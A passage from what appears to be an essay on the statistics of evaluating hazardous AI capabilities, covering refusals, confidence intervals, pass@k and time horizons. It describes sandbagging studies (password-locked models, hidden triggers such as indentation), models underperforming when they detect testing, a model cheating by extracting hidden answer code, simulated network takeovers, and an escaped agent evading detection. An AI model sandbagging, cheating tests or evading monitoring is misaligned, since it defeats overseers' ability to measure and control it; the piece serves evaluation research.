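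Choosing the test in advance prevents an evaluator from looking at the failures and then finding reasons to discard them. Step 4 also excludes output that the model copies from a solution the user pasted into the prompt.

The same step discards answers that a model memorised during training, which makes it a poor fit for hazardous tasks. A model that recites dangerous instructions from its training data hasn't shown that it could work them out, but the instructions are just as useful to the person who reads them. The account partly allows for this by distinguishing a general ability from an ability in a particular environment. A model that has only memorised its answers may still have the ability in an environment where users never ask about anything else. A safety evaluator should count recited answers as successes, and discard them only when predicting how the model will do on problems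 that weren't in its training data.

### Two hundred queries

Suppose an evaluator runs a model once on each of 200 queries for a hazardous task. The model tries on 60 of them and succeeds on 36. On the other 140, it refuses or gives an irrelevant answer. Its raw success rate is 36 out of 200, or 18%. The five-step procedure discards the 140 queries, so the success rate when the model tries is 36 out of 60, or 60%.

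Neither figure necessarily tells us how often the model would succeed if it tried on every query. That depends on u, the success rate it would have had on the 140 queries where it didn't try:

rate if it always tried = (36 + 140u) / 200

The success rate is 18% if the model would have failed on all 140 queries it didn't try, and 88% if it would have succeeded on all of them. It is 60% only if the model would have done as well on those queries as on the ones it tried. Adding more queries of the same kind would reduce the statistical error in these figures, but the range would stay about as wide because it comes from the queries the model didn't try.

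The queries a model tries may well be the easier ones. Simple background questions tend to look innocent, while the hard parts of a hazardous task may be the ones that most obviously call for a refusal. A model may also go off topic when it can't work out how to start. Suppose half of the 200 queries are easy and half are hard. The model tries 50 easy ones and succeeds on 34 (68%), but it tries only 10 hard ones and succeeds on 2 (20%). If it did as well on the remaining queries of each kind, it would succeed on 88 of the 200, or 44%. The 60% success rate on the queries it tried is too high because five sixths of them were easy. The bias can also run the other way, for example if a model refuses bluntly worded simple requests but answers difficult ones worded in technical language.

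The 60% also depends on how the evaluator sorted the outputs. If 12 of the 24 failures only looked like tries, the success rate among tries is 36 out of 48, or 75%. If 20 of the discarded outputs were failed tries, it is 36 out of 80, or 45%. Evaluators should therefore publish the numbers of queries, tries and successes, and the rule for identifying a try, so that readers can work out the rate they need. The raw rate of 18% is a fair estimate of how often people would succeed with the model as it stands, if their requests resemble the test queries. Someone who could stop the model refusing might succeed up to 88% of the time.

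### Why a model might not try

Refusals are usually the easiest failures to explain, and they can make a model look less able than it is. Training a model to refuse mainly changes how often it tries, and may leave its success rate when it does try much the same. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which a small amount of further training undid a model's safety training, which would be surprising if the model had lost the underlying abilities.

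Refusals can also distort scores in the opposite direction. Some researchers who study refusals count any reasonable-looking answer as a success, whether or not it is correct. This measures how often a model tries, so the model in the 200-query example would score 30%. A reader who mistook that score for the share of requests on which the model completed the task would overestimate the danger.

Sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test, is harder to spot. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A model might do badly on purpose to avoid restrictions. A developer might train a model to cheat its tests, much as Volkswagen hid the emissions of its cars. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, by trying and failing to remove a dangerous ability, or by penalising open refusals in training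 so that the model gives poor answers instead. In all of these cases, the evaluator may mistake a wrong answer for the model's best attempt.

Awareness of being tested can lead to either of these. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier findings that leading models can tell when they are being tested and adjust their performance to resemble a weaker system's. Small changes to the prompt don't help much, because the altered prompts are still part of the test. If a model tries less often when a prompt looks like a test, both the raw rate and the range of possible true rates describe its behaviour during testing, and it may succeed more often in ordinary use.

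### Models trained to hide an ability

When a model does badly on a test, researchers usually can't tell whether it is hiding an ability or doesn't have one. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by training a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Because they knew the model had the ability, they could measure how much of it an evaluator would recover without the password.

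By one set of definitions, a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get the model to exhibit it. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, the prompt can tell the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. Without the password, a locked model possesses the capability but doesn't exhibit it.

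Training on good demonstrations easily removed the password locks. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, a single correct example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject often unlocked others as well, even when each subject had its own password. Strictly speaking, further training produces a different model, and how much of it an evaluator should allow is a question about elicitation effort. But one example is unlikely to teach a model to program, so a large improvement from so little training is good evidence that the original model already had the ability.

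The researchers had less success without good demonstrations. When they trained a locked model on examples from a mediocre one, the locked model generally did better than the mediocre one but often much worse than it did with the password. They also tried training the model on its own successes. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions, the researchers trained it on the 64 best, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance at programming but worked much less well for mathematics, because the locked model was imitating one so bad at the subject that it produced few correct solutions to learn from. Evaluators could face the same difficulty with a hazardous task that no one on their team can do. They would have no good demonstrations, and a model that sandbagged consistently would give them no successful attempts to train it on.

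In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were locked. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether evaluators could find out. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a trigger, and a second team had to identify those two. The first team made both, named Cedar and Oak, by training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to imitate one with 8 billion. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, but Oak did so only on hacking exercises. Oak's trigger was two-space indentation in the text describing its tools. It did better with that indentation than with the usual four spaces.

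The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They declared that Cedar was the only one that should be released, and they suspected all three of the innocent models. One of these, Yew, was simply the 8-billion-parameter model with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so they put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. (The rules rewarded confident answers, so they may have overstated their certainty.)

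Cedar also shows a weakness in the test for trying. One question asked how many musical instruments there were in a list that also included a couch and four chairs. With its password, Cedar gave the right answer, 11. Without it, Cedar listed eight items, including the chairs it had just said to ignore, and answered 8. The small model it imitated made a similar mistake and answered 6. A model that imitates a weaker one this closely should respond to a changed question much as the weaker one would, and give much the same answer to a reworded one. It would then pass as trying and failing. Adding the password would expose it, because the password changes the answer despite being irrelevant to the question, but an evaluator who doesn't know the password is unlikely to find it.

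In the second stage, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. After they trained models on a single correct demonstration of a task, Cedar's scores rose so sharply that they identified it as sandbagging. They still classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to try this training on Oak's hacking exercises, where the researchers later found that it would have raised the score by about 35 percentage points. Oak's trigger raised that score by only 13 points, so the training did more than undo the sandbagging. One model that was not sandbagging also improved by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. A jump in the score after training therefore shows that a model can do better, but not whether the model or its developer was hiding something. That is enough for an evaluator who only needs to know how dangerous the model is.

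The investigators also trained the models to stop refusing. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither sandbagger's scores improved. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities with this kind of training, using examples closer to the tests. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model is trying just because they have eliminated its refusals.

The contest involved one team of investigators and, counting a practice round, ten models, which is too few to estimate how often sandbagging would escape detection. A lock that researchers have trained into a model may also be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model arrives at by its own reasoning, because such a model might perform well whenever it appeared to be in training and still underperform elsewhere. But a model that had to reason about when to sandbag, as Cedar and Oak did not, might reveal the sandbagging in what it wrote.

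More recent work tries to recover hidden abilities by intervening inside the model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares a password-locked model's internal activity in two conditions to find the components involved in the lock. In one condition the model responds normally, and in the other the researchers supply the beginning of its response, which brings back part of the hidden ability. They don't use the password in this comparison because an evaluator who had it wouldn't need the method. They use one model trained only to give wrong answers without the password, and another whose internal activity they also trained to change, on the assumption that this makes the ability harder to recover.

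### A threshold, and the model that never tries

Under the conditional account, a model can do a task if, in at least one set-up, the share of its tries that succeed reaches a chosen threshold. The definition requires only that success be reliable, so the evaluator has to choose the threshold. The model in the 200-query example can do the task if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 90%. If a single success could cause enormous harm, even 50% is probably too high.

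Since one good set-up is enough to pass, the evaluator also needs to require a minimum number of tries. Otherwise, a model that tried only twice in a set-up and succeeded both times would get a perfect score. One possible rule is to count a set-up only if the model tries on at least half of the queries. The 200-query test would then give no verdict, because the model tried on only 30% of the queries. This seems right, since the model's true success rate could be anywhere from 18% to 88%.

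If a model never tries, its success rate when trying is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Under a literal reading of the definition, such a model can do the task, because it never tries and fails. Under the five-step procedure, it can't, because it never succeeds in any set-up. Neither conclusion is based on evidence of how the model would do if it tried.

The amendment that helped with Sam gives a clearer answer here. The natural way to judge whether an action is open to a language model is by how likely the model is to produce text that carries it out. A model that is almost certain to refuse would then count as unable to do the task. But someone has to decide how small the chance of doing the task must be, and the conditional account seemed to avoid that question about probability. The answer may also be temporary. Another person can't quickly remove Sam's phobia, but someone who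 has a model's weights may be able to remove its refusals with a little further training.

If a model refuses all 200 queries, an evaluator can report that it never tried and never succeeded, and that its success rate when it does try could be anything from 0% to 100%. To narrow that range, the evaluator needs a set-up in which the model tries, or a version of the model trained to try.

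## What does a success rate over repeated attempts show?

Once an evaluator has a set-up in which the model tries to do the task, the most direct way to find out how easily it succeeds is to run it many times and count the successes. The model's success rate p, also called pass@1, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds in that set-up. If the model succeeds in s out of n attempts, s/n estimates p, but the estimate is poor when n is small.

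Evaluators usually report results for a suite, or collection, of tasks. A suite's success rate is the average of the rates on its tasks, so it depends on what the evaluator includes, as an average over set-ups does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports that the company's coding agents had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. On a suite with equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the agents would have a success rate of 52%, which is far from their rate on either kind.

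### Attempts on the same task

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models on software tasks, runs a model six times on each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It fails every time on another third and gets mixed results on the rest. A second attempt at a task therefore often has the same result as the first.

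Suppose a suite contains 30 tasks like these, and the model's success rate is 100% on ten of them, 0% on ten and 50% on ten. Six attempts at each task make 180 attempts, with an expected average of 50%. Someone who treated them as 180 independent attempts would calculate a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 3.7 percentage points. The correct formula takes account of the differences between tasks:

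standard error = √((B + W/k) / m)

Here m is the number of tasks, k is the number of attempts at each, B is the variance of the success rates between tasks, and W is the average of p(1 − p) across tasks. In the example, B is about 0.167 and W about 0.083, so the standard error is 7.8 points, roughly twice the naive figure. The 180 attempts give about as much precision as 42 independent ones would. Running each task 12 times instead of six would reduce the error only to 7.6 points, whereas doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to 5.5.

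This error applies to a claim about all tasks of the same kind, of which the 30 are a sample. If the evaluator wants only the success rate on these 30 tasks, the error is about 2 points, and more attempts reduce it. But evaluators of hazardous abilities nearly always want the broader claim, because no attacker will face exactly the tasks in the suite.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allows for both sources of error in its tests of hacking skills. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses a hierarchical bootstrap. This method draws tasks at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draws runs at random from each of those tasks and recalculates the result. The researchers did this 1,000 times and reported the range containing the middle 95% of results. The method does not work when a model has failed every attempt at every task,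 because every redrawn sample then contains only failures. The resulting range has no width, and a reader could mistake that for certainty.

### No successes in a hundred attempts

Statisticians have an exact interval for a success rate that does work in such cases, provided the attempts are independent and p stays the same throughout. Its two ends are the values of p that satisfy

P(s or fewer successes in n attempts, if p is the upper end) = 0.025

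P(s or more successes in n attempts, if p is the lower end) = 0.025

The interval runs from a success rate so low that a result as high as the observed one would be unusual to a rate so high that a result as low as the observed one would be unusual. At least 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

If there are no successes, the lower end is simply zero, and the evaluator can put the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

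upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three. With 100 attempts and no successes, the exact bound is 2.95%, so an evaluator can't rule out that the model would succeed about 295 times in 10,000 uses once it is in wide use. The true rate may be far lower, or so close to zero that nobody will ever see a success.

Most tests of difficult tasks use far fewer than 100 attempts. AISI averages five runs per task in its more difficult hacking exercises, and no successes in five runs leaves an upper bound of 45% on the success rate. With METR's six runs, the bound is 39%, so when METR says that a model always fails on some tasks, the model may succeed on one of them a third of the time. A result of zero is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs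 useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The upper bound would be 26% if the models produced ten designs and 1% if they produced 300.

The rule of three also gives too low a bound if an evaluator applies it to a suite of tasks as though every attempt were independent. Suppose the 100 failures are ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model either always or never succeeds at any given task. The repeated attempts then add no information, so the evaluator has ten independent observations instead of 100.

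### Three network attacks out of ten

AISI built a simulated corporate network, called The Last Ones, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack without help. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a later saved version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

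The exact 95% confidence interval is 6.7% to 65.2% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and 26.2% to 87.8% for 6 in 10. The intervals overlap between 26% and 65%, so the checkpoints could have the same success rate. Overlap is only a rough guide, because two rates can differ convincingly even when their intervals overlap a little. Fisher's exact test compares the rates directly. It shows that two equally good checkpoints with nine successes between them would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint.

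The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never finished it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes the version that Anthropic gave to selected partners as much stronger than an early internal one, and attributes some of the disagreement about the model's abilities to people testing different versions. A success rate should therefore be reported with the exact version of the model tested.

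AISI reports that the earlier checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The three full attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged across all its attempts. An evaluator who reported only the average number of steps would have missed the most important difference between the two models, which is that one sometimes took over the network.

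In ordinary speech, whether succeeding 3 times in 10 counts as being able to do something depends on the activity. Someone who has finished three of the ten marathons she entered can run a marathon, but nobody would say that a surgeon can do an operation if only three in ten patients survive it. Luck doesn't plausibly explain Mythos Preview's successes, because a machine like UNIFORM would practically never get through 32 dependent steps. Even a success rate of 6.7%, the lower end of the interval, would worry the owner of a network if attackers could keep trying after many failures. But the model couldn't do the task reliably, and an attacker with only one chance would probably fail.

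The interval also applies only to this network. All ten attempts were at the same task, The Last Ones, and AISI has just two such networks, so the results are weak evidence about how often the model would succeed elsewhere. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access to the network, but does not claim that it could attack well-defended ones.

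### How long a task can a model do?

METR summarises a model's results on a suite of tasks as a time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself works.

To calculate it, METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or uses estimates where it has no reliable times. It then runs the model on every task and fits a curve to the results:

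P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how sharply the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. This is the S-shaped curve from educational testing that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Once METR has fitted h and β, it can calculate the horizon at any other success rate.

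The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. On the suite that METR used until January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. When METR released the figures for GPT-5, the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that they were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. Two points determine the curve, so these figures also imply horizons at other rates. In the table, the 50% and 80% rows give METR's figures, and the 20% and 99% rows are calculated from the formula.

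| Success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 13 hours | about 52 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | about 7 seconds |

Opus 4.5 looks twice as capable as GPT-5 at a 50% success rate, about equal at 80%, and worse at 99%. The calculated rows deserve little weight because they extend the curve well beyond what the data can support. METR declines to report a 99% horizon for similar reasons, since measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result. Still, the table shows why "this model can do five-hour tasks" and "this model can do half-hour tasks" may both be fair summaries of the same test. If a one-in-five success rate would be enough to cause harm, even the five-hour figure is too low, because it is based on a 50% success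 rate.

The curve also assumes that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both 80% figures in the table are in the flat region, where a small change in a model's success rate could change its horizon substantially.

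METR's suite has too few long tasks to measure long horizons reliably. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on that suite. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique posted on a forum, argues that once METR assumes this shape for the curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the upward trend.

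AISI has only six hacking tasks that it expects to take a human eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a low token limit, so the tests couldn't show how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since reported METR results from a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

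A horizon on well-specified test tasks may not carry over to ordinary work, either. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research task that AI can complete. OpenAI estimated in October that its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, whereas METR had put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that spring. The comparison is loose because the agents and the ways of judging success were different, but it supports Naam's main point. Assuming that the same gap applies to hazardous tasks would be risky, because some of them, such as breaking into a computer, have results that are easy to check, much like METR's test tasks.

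### When a model cheats

A time horizon can change even more with the success condition than with the chosen rate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to get a better result. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

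| How METR treats detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | far beyond the suite's reliable range |

The problem is much like the one with the 140 queries that a model didn't try, because nobody knows how often Sol would have succeeded if it had done the work as instructed. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol would never have succeeded, and counting it as success assumes that it always would have. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why that interval is so wide.

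METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used other test scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. It also suspects that the wording of the tasks and of the scaffold's prompts affects how often models cheat, so the same model might have cheated at a different rate in a different set-up.

How to score a stolen answer on a hazardous task depends on the harm. If a programming exercise stands in for the ability to do AI research, stealing the answer is poor evidence of that ability, and METR's standard method makes sense. If the exercise stands in for the ability to break into protected systems, a model that gets hold of a hidden file may have demonstrated the ability the evaluator is worried about, since a real attacker wouldn't care whether the route was the intended one. An evaluator can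 score each attempt both ways, which takes almost no extra work and lets readers use whichever result suits their purpose.

### Succeeding every time

Some harms require a model to succeed repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all k attempts succeed is p^k. A model with a 90% success rate therefore has only about a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

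For a suite of tasks, the evaluator has to calculate p^k for each task before averaging. In the example with 30 tasks, the model would succeed on all six attempts at about 34% of the tasks, because it never fails on a third of them. Raising the average success rate of 50% to the sixth power would instead give less than 2%. To estimate the chance of k successes in a row from s successes in n attempts, the evaluator can calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes, which is C(s, k)/C(n, k). For three attacks in a row on The Last Ones, this gives 20 groups out of 120, or 17%, for the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and 1 in 120 for the earlier one.

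Reliability matters most when a single failure would end the attempt or expose the attacker. An AI agent that had escaped its developer's control would have to avoid detection every day. If its chance of avoiding detection were 99% each day, it would have less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. At 99.9%, it would have about a 69% chance. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty. In a well-monitored network, one conspicuous mistake in 32 steps might stop the attack, so the success rate could be well below 3 in 10.

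Reliability also matters when users can't check the model's answers. A novice who can't tell good instructions from bad ones gets little from a model that is right one time in ten, and may harm themselves more than others. However, one success is enough when the attacker can recognise it and keep what it gains, as with a stolen file or a newly discovered flaw in widely used software. For such harms, the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) is more informative than the chance of succeeding every time.

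### A limit and a margin of error

An evaluator can turn the success rate into a rule by choosing a limit r. The upper 95% confidence bound on the model's success rate must be below r before the evaluator concludes that the model cannot easily do the task. The table shows how many attempts it takes to get the bound below r.

| Limit r | Attempts needed with no successes | Attempts needed with one success |
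|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

How low r should be depends on the harm, but the rule always puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model is safe. A small test can't clear a model, since ten attempts with no successes still leave an upper bound of 26%. Under the opposite rule, which treats a model as unable to do the task until the lower bound rises above r, the easiest way to pass would be to test very little.

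With a limit of 5%, the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview can easily complete the simulated attack, because the whole interval for its success rate lies above the limit. With a limit of 50%, the result is undecided for both checkpoints, because their intervals include the limit. Many results will be undecided in this way. The evaluator can then run more attempts or, if that is too expensive, treat the model as able to perform the task easily.

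The evaluator has to fix the number of attempts in advance, because testing until the bound falls below r will clear too many models. Testing many hazards also raises the chance of wrongly clearing a model. If a model's success rate is exactly at the limit for each of 20 independent hazards, the rule has up to a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it on each one, and up to a 64% chance of doing so on at least one. The evaluator should also apply the rule to each task separately where possible, because the average success rate can be low even if the model always completes one hazardous task.

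Evaluators seldom state a rule this explicitly, but some publish the interval with their judgement. METR described OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk improvement on earlier models and estimated its 50% time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. If there were a limit on the time horizon, the figure to compare with it would be the upper end of the range, 350 minutes, which is more than twice the central estimate.

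The upper bound accounts only for chance variation in the results. It doesn't correct for refusals, and it applies only to the set-up the evaluator tested, so a user with more tokens or a better scaffold may have a much higher success rate.

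## Is one success in many attempts enough?

When an attacker needs only one recognisable success, the figure that matters is pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model's success rate is 1 in 100,000, a test of a thousand attempts will almost certainly record no successes. But the chance of at least one success is about 63% in 100,000 attempts and about 95% in 300,000.

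If a model has any chance of succeeding on a single attempt, its pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. With no limit on k, even UNIFORM, the random-token machine, would count as able to do everything. A claim based on pass@k must therefore state k and give a way to find the success among the failures.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited test

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used pass@k to test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs. It solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts. Running exactly k attempts and noting whether any succeeded gives a noisy estimate, so the researchers ran 200 attempts per problem and calculated pass@k from those. If c of n attempts succeed, their estimate is

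1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of these groups that contain only failures.

Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts and the evaluator wants pass@5. Of the 15,504 possible groups of five attempts, 8,568 contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504 = 0.447. Putting the observed rate of 10% into the first formula gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.410, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. It is equivalent to drawing five attempts from the 20 with repeats allowed, so the same failure may be drawn twice, whereas five real attempts are all different.

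The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an estimated pass@5 of 92%. Given the confidence interval on the success rate, pass@5 could be anywhere from 29% to over 99%. If a model never succeeds, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k, which is misleading. After 20 failures in 20 attempts, the upper 95% bound on pass@5 is still 53%, and the bound on pass@20 is 95%. For any n, the bound on pass@n after n failures is 95%, so another n attempts could still be very likely to include a success.

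The best set-up also depends on k, the number of attempts. For one of the smaller Codex models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for 100. Higher temperatures make the outputs more varied, which helps when only one has to be right. An evaluator who tunes the set-up for pass@1 and then calculates pass@100 from the results may therefore underestimate a user's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

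### Why averages rise slowly

The first formula applies to a single task. The average over a suite of tasks rises much more slowly with k. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed this by running models up to 10,000 times per problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, had an average success rate of 0.02% per attempt on a set of competitive programming problems, and it solved 7.1% of them within 10,000 attempts each. If its success rate had been 0.02% on every problem, it would have solved about 86%.

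The average lags because a few attempts are enough to solve most of the tasks the model is fairly good at, and further attempts add little. In the earlier example of 30 tasks, the model always succeeds on ten, succeeds half the time on another ten and never succeeds on the rest. Its average chance of at least one success is 50% with one attempt at each task and 66% with six. On a single task with a 50% success rate, six attempts would give a 98% chance of at least one success.

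Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the shape of the average in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On each task, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But in Brown and colleagues' results, the average failure rate across tasks roughly follows a power law, so at large k it is proportional to k^(−b) for some constant b. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this happens when the suite contains enough tasks with success rates close to zero. Specifically, the density of tasks with success rate p must be proportional to p^(b−1) near zero.

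For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). That rate falls to 10% after nine attempts and to 1% after 99. If b is 0.5, more of the tasks are very hard, and each tenfold reduction in failures takes a hundred times as many attempts.

The researchers checked this on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that models usually refuse. The failure rate on each item fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average across items usually followed a power law. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which complied with every harmful request within the number of attempts allowed. Its average failure rate fell faster than any power law because there were no very resistant requests to slow the decline.

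A slowly rising average therefore gives little reassurance about a particular hazardous task. If the success rate on that task is 1 in 1,000, a thousand attempts will probably produce a success, even if that success barely changes the average. Reporting how success rates are spread across tasks would be more informative. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) does this with a function that gives, for any rate t, the share of tasks on which the model's success rate is at most t. A model would probably complete a task within 1,000 attempts if its success rate on that task were above 0.07%, and a reader could use the function to find the share of such tasks. But when there are only a few attempts at each task, the observed rates vary more than the true ones, because even equally hard tasks get different scores by chance.

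### Forecasting what a small test misses

A developer may want to know what will happen over a hundred thousand requests after testing only a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, devised a way to estimate this. They start from the fact that different wordings of a request have different success rates. If n users each make one request, the probability of at least one success is

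1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

This is pass@k with a separate success rate for each attempt. Much of the risk often comes from the few wordings with the highest success rates, so the researchers forecast the highest rate in a larger set of requests.

The success rates they need are far too small to measure by counting successes. For most of their experiments, they instead chose a particular harmful answer and calculated its probability by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each of its tokens. They then transformed the success rates so that the extreme values fall roughly on a line, and fitted a line to the ten most successful requests in the test. Under this method, the logarithm of the best success rate shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

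Suppose the best of 100 requests has a success rate of 10^−6, and the best of 1,000 has a rate of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the best of 10,000 will have a rate of about 1 in 460, and the best of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 requests with one attempt at each would probably have produced no successes.

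The researchers tested this on requests for instructions concerning 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest success rate among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the method underestimated the highest rate in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

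Using a fixed answer also misses answers that say the same thing in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers instead sampled answers and looked for a keyword that indicated useful content. The method then correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the best request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

No forecast covered more than a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, and the larger set always came from the same source as the test set. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may change their requests in response to the model's behavior. Their method is therefore better suited to estimating what many ordinary or careless users will come across than what a determined user will find. Extending it from a thousand requests to the billions that a popular model receives would mean assuming that the line holds across six orders of magnitude, twice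 as many as the researchers tested.

### Finding the one that worked

Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is the score of someone who can always pick out the best of k outputs. Programmers come close to this when they have good automatic tests, but many other users do not. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) divides the probability of success into two parts:

P(success) = P(a correct answer appears) × P(the user picks it, given that it appears)

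More attempts make it more likely that at least one answer is correct, but they can make the correct answer harder to pick out, because there are more wrong answers to choose from. Brown and colleagues measured both effects on mathematics problems. A Llama 3 model produced at least one correct answer on 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts per problem, and on 98.4% with 10,000. The researchers then selected answers without knowing which were right, either by taking the most common one or by using another model to score them. The best selection method chose a correct answer on 40.5% of the problems with 100 attempts and on 41.4% with 10,000.

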